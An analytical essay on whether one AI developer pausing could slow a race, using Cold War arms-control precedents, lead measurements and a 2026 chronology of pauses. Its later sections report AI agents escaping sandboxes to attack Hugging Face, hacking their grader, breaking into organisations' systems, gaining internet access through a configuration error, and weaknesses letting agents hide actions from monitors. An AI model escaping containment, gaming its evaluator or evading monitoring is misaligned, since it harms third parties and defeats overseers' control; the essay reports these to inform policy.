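The pause also left out a competitor, France, which tested its first bomb in February 1960. Soviet leaders later cited the French tests as a reason to resume testing. President Eisenhower had given them another excuse at the end of 1959, when he declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the pause, although it did not resume testing itself.

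In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the offer several times and in 1986 let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that a country which relies on nuclear deterrence has to test its weapons, and that the Soviet Union had stopped only after completing its programme of tests. The United States carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Gorbachev had offered more evidence of good faith than anyone in 1958, but it couldn't persuade a government that wanted to keep testing whatever its rival did. In the terms of the two payoff tables, he was offering a solution to a trust dilemma to a government with the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

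### Osgood's small steps

Between the two moratoria, the psychologist Charles Osgood developed a method for starting a mutual slowdown through unilateral restraint. In October 1961, a few weeks after the Soviet tests resumed, The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported a talk in which he said that every move in the Cold War brought a military reaction and a "psychological mirror image". He thought conciliatory acts might be reciprocated in the same way as threats.

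Charles Osgood's 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, proposed a method called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a step, invites a response, and carries the step out without first demanding a promise in return. Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step has to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it, but large and clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed. The first side can take a bigger step if the rival responds in kind, or reverse course without losing much if it doesn't.

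In the trust dilemma table, A needs less confidence in B to take a small step than to stop completely. Suppose both developers are racing and get 1 each. If A stops completely, it gets 3 when B follows and 0 when B doesn't. A risks 1 to gain 2, so it should stop only if it thinks B is more than one third likely to follow. If A instead takes a step a tenth as large, it loses 0.1 when B ignores it. Assuming that a response from B would lead to full mutual restraint, A risks 0.1 to gain 2, so about a 5% chance of B responding is enough.

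This arithmetic assumes that a rival who matches the first step will match the rest. But a rival who plans to cheat can also match early steps that require giving up little, then race once the other side has slowed substantially.

Bunn's main example is Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and by August the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones. Both sides also reduced their production of material for bombs, their defence budgets and their front-line troops in Central Europe. The case fits Osgood's description closely, since Kennedy could have resumed testing and other countries could see whether he had. It is harder to judge how much the announcement itself achieved, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight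 months earlier and their diplomats had been discussing a test ban for years. Underground testing also went on for decades.

Gorbachev's moratorium had the same form and failed, which suggests the method's success depends mostly on what the other side wants. Nixon's renunciation doesn't fit GRIT, because he gave up a whole class of weapons at once and had no reliable way to see how the other side responded. The 1958 moratorium began with gestures like those Osgood proposed, but neither side followed them with a larger step.

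### The cuts of autumn 1991

The largest reciprocal cuts came as the Soviet Union was collapsing. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* lists the pledges. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to bring home and destroy all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and, in normal circumstances, to stop deploying tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. On 5 October Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, and to move tactical nuclear weapons from ships and submarines into storage. Boris Yeltsin extended the Russian pledges in January 1992.

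The United States finished its withdrawals that year and destroyed around 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missiles. Nobody can say as precisely what Russia did. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons, a difference about twice the size of the entire American tactical arsenal overseas. In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia wouldn't say what had become of several types of weapon covered by the pledges. In 2007 a Russian general listed large cuts but offered no way to check them.

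Moscow responded in eight days to an offer that included no inspection. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, say that its reasons for doing so closely matched Washington's, and that a chief concern was control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*, a Los Angeles Times analysis from September 1991, noted that Gorbachev had urged many of the same measures for years, and that modern conventional explosives could do almost everything short-range nuclear weapons had once been designed to do.

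Each side therefore had a good reason to give up many of these weapons even if the other kept its own. The cuts show that governments can act quickly without a treaty when their interests coincide. They are much weaker evidence about a race in which each side would gain by continuing while the other stopped. Bush's pledges resembled GRIT only in part. He announced them publicly and invited a response, but they were large from the start, and a government can't easily reverse the destruction of thousands of weapons.

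### The biologists' pause

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could create bacteria carrying new toxins, antibiotic resistance, or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The following February, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre and agreed to let most of the work resume under safeguards. AI researchers drew up principles for their own field at the same centre in 2017.

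No one had legal power to enforce the pause, but biologists had other reasons to respect it. Scientists gain credit by publishing, and they couldn't publish a forbidden experiment without admitting they had done it. Public agencies paid for much of the research and could withdraw their money. The technique also had little commercial value at the time. Genentech, the first company to build a large business on it, was founded in 1976.

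The biologists also used the pause to match laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and they called for weakened strains of bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. Scientists could then resume their research at a tolerable risk, which made the pause easier to accept and gave it a natural end. AI developers don't yet have an equivalent way to study dangerous capabilities in a system that couldn't do harm if it escaped.

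But the pause covered only open science. Leitenberg reports that the expanded Soviet weapons programme aimed to use the new molecular genetics to make microbes more virulent, hardier and resistant to antibiotics. Its scientists didn't need to publish, and the biologists at Asilomar had no way to find out about their work.

### Races against a rival who was not racing

Governments have also raced because they misjudged a rival. The Manhattan Project grew out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb was unlikely to affect the war, and its scientists continued with a small research effort. Late in 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little they had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. Almost all of his colleagues stayed,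 and the United States tested its first weapon in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

The "missile gap" followed a similar course. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American analysts predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States already had more but still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

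In both cases, the programme already had budgets, staff and political support by the time good information arrived, and it continued despite the correction. A government that wants evidence about a rival to influence its decisions has to collect that evidence early. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts that states far apart will compete less once they learn the truth, but it leaves out the tendency of established programmes to continue.

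In 2024, Rendall and colleagues note, a congressional commission on China recommended that the United States create a programme like the Manhattan Project to be first to AGI. If China is not yet racing, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, the recommendation repeats the mistake that launched the original project. Biological weapons show the opposite error. In the 1970s the United States had disarmed, while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its programme. A developer or state can therefore be wrong to think a rival is racing, or wrong to think it is holding back. Assuming the worst doesn't solve the problem, because an unnecessary race has dangers of its own.

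### How well the cases fit AI

In these cases, the side whose rival cheated never suffered a serious defeat, but this may be only weak support for unilateral restraint in AI. Both superpowers kept large nuclear arsenals throughout, so neither could gain much by testing a few more bombs or storing more germs. An AI company that falls far behind has no comparable protection against losing its customers and staff. A state that falls behind might have some protection, if Fearon is right that even very advanced AI couldn't disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

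The parties had also given up things they could do without. Germ weapons and nuclear artillery were of little use to a superpower, and the biologists lost a few months of work. By contrast, a frontier developer that stops improving its models holds back its main product. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the 1975 Asilomar meeting with keeping research from outrunning the understanding of its risks. But it argues that commercial rivals, unlike scientific ones, rarely hold back, and it compares the AI industry to a gold rush. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Because aviation is heavily regulated, the example also weakens the hope that regulators, courts and customers will always punish carelessness enough to prevent it.

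Restraint also depends on how many parties are involved. The United States and the Soviet Union could make the nuclear cuts of 1991 between themselves, but the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 was complicated by a single outsider, France. AI has several frontier developers in at least two countries, and others close behind them.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the nuclear analogy fails mainly because AI is harder to inspect. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, while civilian and military AI are closely intertwined and often do the same things. To verify either use, an inspector would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

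Biological weapons are more like AI than nuclear weapons are in how easily military work can be disguised as civilian. Biopreparat, for example, hid its military work inside apparently civilian institutes. The comparison is discouraging, although large-scale AI training needs data centres, which are harder to hide than a fermenter. The Biopreparat case also suggests that well-placed insiders may be the best source of evidence, because an institute director revealed what years of outside observation had not.

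Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" instead of trying to control AI as a whole. The members would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Companies would join to gain access to government contracts and avoid being shut out of profitable markets. These standards could reduce the fear of a hidden weapon, but they wouldn't slow the development of a civilian system that was dangerous in itself.

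The possible loss of human control is the deepest difference between AI and most of the earlier cases. Of the dangers Rendall and colleagues see in an AI race, it is the only one without a parallel in past arms races. They expect policymakers to find it hard to take seriously, because nobody has experience of a superintelligent system. A government that secretly kept its germ weapons or nuclear shells expected them to make it safer. If advanced AI can escape human control, a secret programme endangers its developer as well as everyone else.

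The recombinant DNA pause is the closest precedent, because the biologists feared an accident in their own laboratories more than a rival's success. Each laboratory that stopped removed one possible source of an accident, so it had a reason to stop even if the others continued. An arms race rarely provides such a reason, and an AI developer has it only to the extent that its rivals wouldn't soon build an equally dangerous system.

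## How much time one developer's pause would buy

The further behind a rival is, the longer it would take to build an equally dangerous system. Suppose the leading developer stops improving its models for a time *D*, while its nearest rival, which is a time *L* behind, continues at its usual speed. The frontier, meaning the capability of the best model anywhere, stays where it is until the leader resumes or the rival catches up, then advances at the old speed. The pause therefore delays all later progress by *D* or *L*, whichever is shorter.

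The table shows the result for a six-week pause (42 days), counting a month as 30 days.

| Lead before the pause | Delay to the frontier | Leader's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42 days behind |
| One month | 30 days | 12 days behind |
| Three months | 42 days | 48 days ahead |

Once a developer's lead is gone, pausing longer doesn't delay the frontier any further. With a one-month lead, a developer that stopped for a year would delay the frontier by one month and end up 11 months behind. Separate pauses draw on the same lead, so two six-week pauses would use up almost all of a three-month lead.

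These figures are upper limits because they are based on a complete stop to the leader's research. Lifland estimated that if the leader only postponed a pretraining run by six weeks, the delay would be two or three days.

*L* is the lead over the nearest developer that keeps working. If the company in second place joins the pause, the lead over the third company sets the limit. If every American company joins, the limit is probably the lead over China.

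### How far apart the developers are

The research organisation Epoch AI has published most of the measurements of general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Both sources compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which developers keep on their own systems.

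| Who leads whom | Lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One top US developer over the next | About 5 to 8 weeks | Epoch's index scores, February to April 2026, converted into time |
| US developers over Chinese ones | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch's index, 2023 to 2025 |
| Closed models over open ones | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch's index, January to May 2026 |
| Closed over open, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
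| Closed over open, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months | Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 |

Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point gap equals a little under four weeks of progress.

The first row applies this rate to individual models. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out within two weeks of each other. They scored 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6, a spread of about five weeks' progress. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out a week after Claude Opus 4.7 and scored two points higher, a gap of nearly eight weeks' progress. Each of these scores has an uncertainty range about ten points wide, so even the order of the models is doubtful.

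The top position also changes quickly. GPT-4 held it for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no later model has kept it for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time at the top is about seven weeks. A company sometimes displaces its own model, so a model's time at the top isn't quite the same as its developer's lead over rivals.

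To measure China's lag, Epoch AI calculated for each day how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

For open models, Epoch used a more lenient rule. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule gives the four-month lag. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. The average gap in score was eight points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

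The choice of rule probably explains much of the difference between the table's figures for Chinese and open models. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so the two comparisons cover many of the same systems. Yet for almost the same period, from 2023 to late 2025, Epoch put the average lag at seven months for Chinese models and three for open ones.

An analyst measuring the lag must also choose what to compare the lagging model with, because developers release models in steps. The options, according to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, are the frontier model that scored just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through all the frontier models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. It came out five months after Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months after GPT-5.

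The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Epoch suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. But outsiders can't check private tests. A commenter on *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* notes that a sceptic could dismiss an American agency's finding that American models do best on tests only the agency can run.

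AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks. The open models AISI tested in 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months. AISI warns that the narrower gap doesn't show whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. The later figures, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, suggest that the gap hasn't kept shrinking. The newest open model was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, and open models were about 7 months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

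A percentage gap between two models' scores is a poor measure of the time between them. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. On Epoch's index, a 5% gap at the frontier is more than half a year of progress.

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch points out that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models, so the true lag of open models is probably longer than measured. The measured gap between two closed developers could be too long or too short.

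For an American developer acting alone, the relevant lead is the five to eight weeks in the first row. At best, a six-week pause would gain most or all of those six weeks, and a one-year pause would gain hardly more. That is far short of the one or two extra years that Amodei wants for alignment. If all American developers stopped together, their lead over China would allow a pause of perhaps four to seven months.

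### When rivals change speed

Rivals may not keep to their usual speed. Let *r* be the nearest rival's speed during the pause, as a multiple of normal. The rival makes *rD* of progress, and the first *L* of it only closes the gap. If everyone then returns to normal speed, the delay is *D* − (*rD* − *L*), or the whole of *D* if the rival never draws level. For the same six-week pause:

| Lead before the pause | Rival 25% faster | Rival unchanged | Rival 25% slower |
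|---|---|---|---|
| None | Frontier arrives 10.5 days sooner | No delay | 10.5 days |
| One month | 19.5 days | 30 days | 40.5 days |
| Three months | 42 days | 42 days | 42 days |

A reaction matters most when the lead is short. With no lead, a pause can even speed up the frontier.

Rivals might speed up because they could now take the lead. They could also win the paused company's customers, hire its staff and rent any chips it gave up. But a company that already uses all its chips can't do much more in six weeks. Rivals might instead slow down because they face less pressure, as the remaining labs do in Gan's model.

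Followers also learn from the leader by reading its published methods, and some train their models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. When British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, it beat the open model GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. A rival that relies on copying may catch up and then struggle to go further. With a one-month lead, if the rival caught up after 30 days and then moved at half speed, the delay would increase from 30 days to 36.

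However, if only one developer paused, such rivals would lose little, because they could copy from the other leading developers. The effect would be larger if all the leading developers paused. Mowshowitz doubts that China would advance the frontier much after catching up, which is one reason he thinks the United States has more room for caution than Amodei believes.

### Replacement by a less careful developer

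In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Sloan, *The architecture of a pause*, 2026). It wanted developers to be able to verify that others had stopped too. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) replies that governments wouldn't trust each other enough to stop or let others inspect their technology, and that nobody could enforce a pause on a large power that refused.

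If that is right, a developer that wants a pause has to start one itself. In the online debate that followed, some people urged Anthropic to do so. One proposal was for it to stop capability work for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify the pause, and ask its rivals to join.

Opponents of a lone pause fear that a less careful company would take the lead. This can happen only if the pause lasts longer than the developer's lead. A developer three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be first. If it were only five weeks ahead and stopped for three months, it would fall about eight weeks behind.

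Whether losing the lead is worth the time gained depends on how much the leader's care reduces the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the front-runner's AI would carry a 10% risk of disaster and its replacement's a 15% risk. The delay would then have to lower the risk by more than five percentage points to be worth losing the lead. If each month of delay lowered it by one point, five weeks would lower it by only slightly more than one.

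Supporters of a lone pause replied that it may not matter who leads. If alignment is easy enough for a capable AI to do most of the work, a reckless developer would also use AI for it, since it doesn't want to lose control either. If alignment is extremely hard, even a careful developer will fail. But this argument leaves out the cases in between, where only careful developers succeed. Amodei thinks alignment falls in that middle range. In his view, the danger depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can examine the model's internal workings, and whether it is willing to hold the model back.

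Even in the middle range, a careful developer that stays in the race also speeds it up, because its releases show rivals what is possible and give them something to copy. Amodei accepts this, so his case holds only if Anthropic's good influence outweighs the speed it adds, and nobody has measured either effect.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questions whether rushing helps even a selfish developer. In a 2023 essay for TIME, she argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Sprinting could break the ice under everyone, but one person considers it because he thinks he would be more careful than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

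Whether sprinting pays depends, on her account, on five things:

- how much safety a slower pace buys
- how far one party's precautions protect everyone
- whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster
- how much danger each extra sprinter adds
- how the others respond

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that the companies' speed doesn't prove that speed is in their interest. The earlier numerical example, in which a second racer doubled the chance of disaster, fits her argument. But it also shows that a developer convinced that one more racer adds almost no danger still has a selfish reason to race.

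### Influence, research and money

A company that stops may also lose its influence over laws and industry practices. Opponents of a lone pause wanted Anthropic to keep gaining customers, recruit the best researchers, and use its success to win over governments and other companies. On this view, ministers will listen more closely to the maker of the best model than to a company that has stopped developing them.

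But a company can pause briefly and stay in the industry. In the one-month case above, the former leader ends up 12 days behind. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that a company in second place can still prompt its rivals to be more careful. An indefinite pause, however, would leave a company several generations behind, making it much harder to attract staff or set an example.

Safety researchers also need advanced models to study. A developer that stops training keeps its existing models, and its best one remains at the frontier until a rival passes it. After that, its researchers could examine open models in full, since anyone can download their parameters. AISI notes that some kinds of safety research need this access. By the measurements above, open models would be roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. They may be recent enough for studying many faults, but too old for studying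 a danger that appears only in the newest systems.

The objection about lost revenue is harder to answer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models can now do many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. A paused company could keep selling its existing models, but its customers would have cheaper substitutes within months. Falling income would then make it harder to pay for computing power and staff, including safety staff.

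Supporters of a lone pause pointed out that earlier decisions that looked costly, such as Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, seemed to help its reputation and sales. Opponents answered that a halt to all model improvements would be harder to turn into good publicity than one lost contract.

### What others would learn from a costly pause

What a developer gives up by pausing could also make the pause persuasive. Suppose a rival thinks it equally likely that Anthropic sincerely fears a disaster and that it is exaggerating for publicity. A public statement is easy to make, so suppose a sincere company has a 90% chance of making one and an exaggerating company has a 60% chance. Reading the statement then raises the rival's belief that Anthropic is sincere from 50% to 60%. A long pause is a much bigger sacrifice. If a sincere company has a 30% chance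 of pausing and an exaggerating one has a 3% chance, seeing a pause raises that belief from 50% to 91%. These probabilities are invented, but the effect depends only on a pause being much less attractive to an exaggerating company than to a sincere one.

A rival would learn from a pause what Anthropic believes, but that belief may be wrong. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026. One participant in the online debate thought politicians would mostly have dismissed that decision as arrogance or hype if it had been their only evidence. But Anthropic had named a specific danger, the model's hacking ability, and others could test the claim. If the company paused over a general fear of losing control, its reason would be harder to verify. It would also be unclear when the company could resume, and resuming without much progress might weaken the message.

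Supporters expected the three-month pause to put heavy pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose chief executives they said had spoken of stopping if others did. They also thought that Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were unlikely to catch up much in three months. Epoch's scores support this for China but not for Meta, whose Muse Spark scored about three points less than GPT-5.5 in April, a gap of under three months. If Anthropic were leading by five weeks, the delay would be five weeks if it paused alone and about eleven and a half if OpenAI and Google joined. If there were a one-in-four chance of them joining, the expected delay would be between six and seven weeks.

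The larger question in the debate was whether a lone pause would make a lasting global agreement more likely. One opponent thought it would make an agreement less likely, because Anthropic would give up its position for a gesture it could make only once. Another suggested waiting until more researchers at other companies shared the concern. But a developer can gain time by pausing only while it is ahead, and since early 2024 the top model has typically stayed in first place for about seven weeks.

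## What AI developers and governments have done

Developers promised to hold back long before they had reason to, and they kept wide discretion over when their promises applied. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI, which would have to stop competing, also decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally".

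### Promises before the summer of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a pause that included every key developer and that outsiders could check, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. No major developer stopped. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

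The signatories were asking for coordinated restraint, but OpenAI was unusually well placed to act alone. GPT-4 kept first place for about a year, so the company could probably have stopped for six months, delayed everyone by the same amount, and still been ahead. However, nobody at OpenAI could have known in 2023 how long its rivals would take to catch up.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

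The exception makes some sense, because a developer with no lead can't delay the frontier by stopping. But the top American developers were only about five to eight weeks apart that spring, so the exception may cover the normal state of the industry, depending on what Anthropic considers a significant lead. OpenAI had already given itself an exception for careless rivals in 2025, so a third company that released a powerful, badly protected model could free both companies from their promises at once.

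### Hugging Face and the August pauses

In mid-July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR (2026), which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Nobody had asked them to attack those targets. Amodei notes that they also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

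On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking ability, and it paused internal work that fell short of a stricter security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let projects resume one at a time after checking them.

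Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. Accounts of the reason differ. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack. Reuters, in CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, wrote that the attack had prompted the two-week pause.

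OpenAI's reason for pausing matters for predicting what it will do next. Its safety framework already committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. If the company was following that rule, it should pause again for the next model that crosses a threshold. If it was reacting to a public embarrassment, it may not pause again until there is another one.

OpenAI said the new standards had taken substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its research. It gave a figure only for its expanded monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. A developer with a fixed supply of chips could therefore do about 17% less work with those models, and the monitoring still needs the extra computing power after a pause ends.

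But the delay was short, and OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. AFP (2026) reported that selected customers began to get access on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Astra then scored higher than any earlier model on Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI evidently remained among the leaders despite the August pauses.

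They also left much of the research running. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every working day of human labour. A day of an agent's effort may be worth much less than a day of a person's, but a pause has to slow this kind of work if the danger comes from recursive self-improvement. Fortune also reported that a different swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had failed to disclose it. A rival would have reason to want more evidence of OpenAI's restraint than the company's own announcements.

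Anthropic also held back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Both companies had had accidents of their own, so it is hard to tell whether either influenced the other.

Other developers kept releasing models. Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer on 10 August, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the US to lower barriers for open models, according to Hindustan Times (2026). 9to5Mac (2026) reported that xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and Bloomberg (2026) reported that China's DeepSeek released a test model on 21 August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta with OpenAI. However, companies usually finish most of a model's training well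 before release, so these dates don't show how fast anyone was training that month.

### Agreement in September, and a second stop

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that two things had changed his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face agents had shown what a badly aligned swarm would do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But the only step Anthropic promised to take regardless of what its rivals did was to admit embedded evaluators.

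Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). ANI (2026) reported that he also promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat (2026), and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. There is hardly a dilemma when the problem is a fault in one product, because the company can wait until it has fixed it, but such a delay doesn't help if the danger is the speed of the whole field.

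Supporters of a lone pause had also counted on Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, to stop if others did. That hasn't been tested yet, because the others haven't stopped.

Eight days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI had another escape. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also stopped using those models internally. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

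OpenAI used the pause to set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws before it resumed, and reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. Two outside reviewers, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, disclosed on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

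Two of OpenAI's competitors went ahead with new models during its 11-day pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted initial access, on 30 September (9to5Google, 2026). Companies plan launches well ahead, and 11 days is very little time to decide to join a pause, so this is weak evidence about whether they would have joined a longer one.

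Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse and reduces the developer's income, but it slows the race less than it appears to, because the developer can still use the model in its own research.

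### 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the relevant passage on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In it, Amodei explains that the company wanted to improve alignment and the protection of its model weights before training the next generation. He adds that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

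Anthropic also used the pause to reassign staff. Dozens of engineers had already moved from building capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company also began training sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei concedes will make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it. He says the delay will continue if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

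Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point, because the measured gap between the top two developers is about six weeks. Lifland's estimate of a two- or three-day delay to dangerous capabilities is also plausible, because Anthropic may give up several weeks of its commercial position and still delay those capabilities by only a few days.

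OpenAI's statement followed a few hours later. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Society could relax these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

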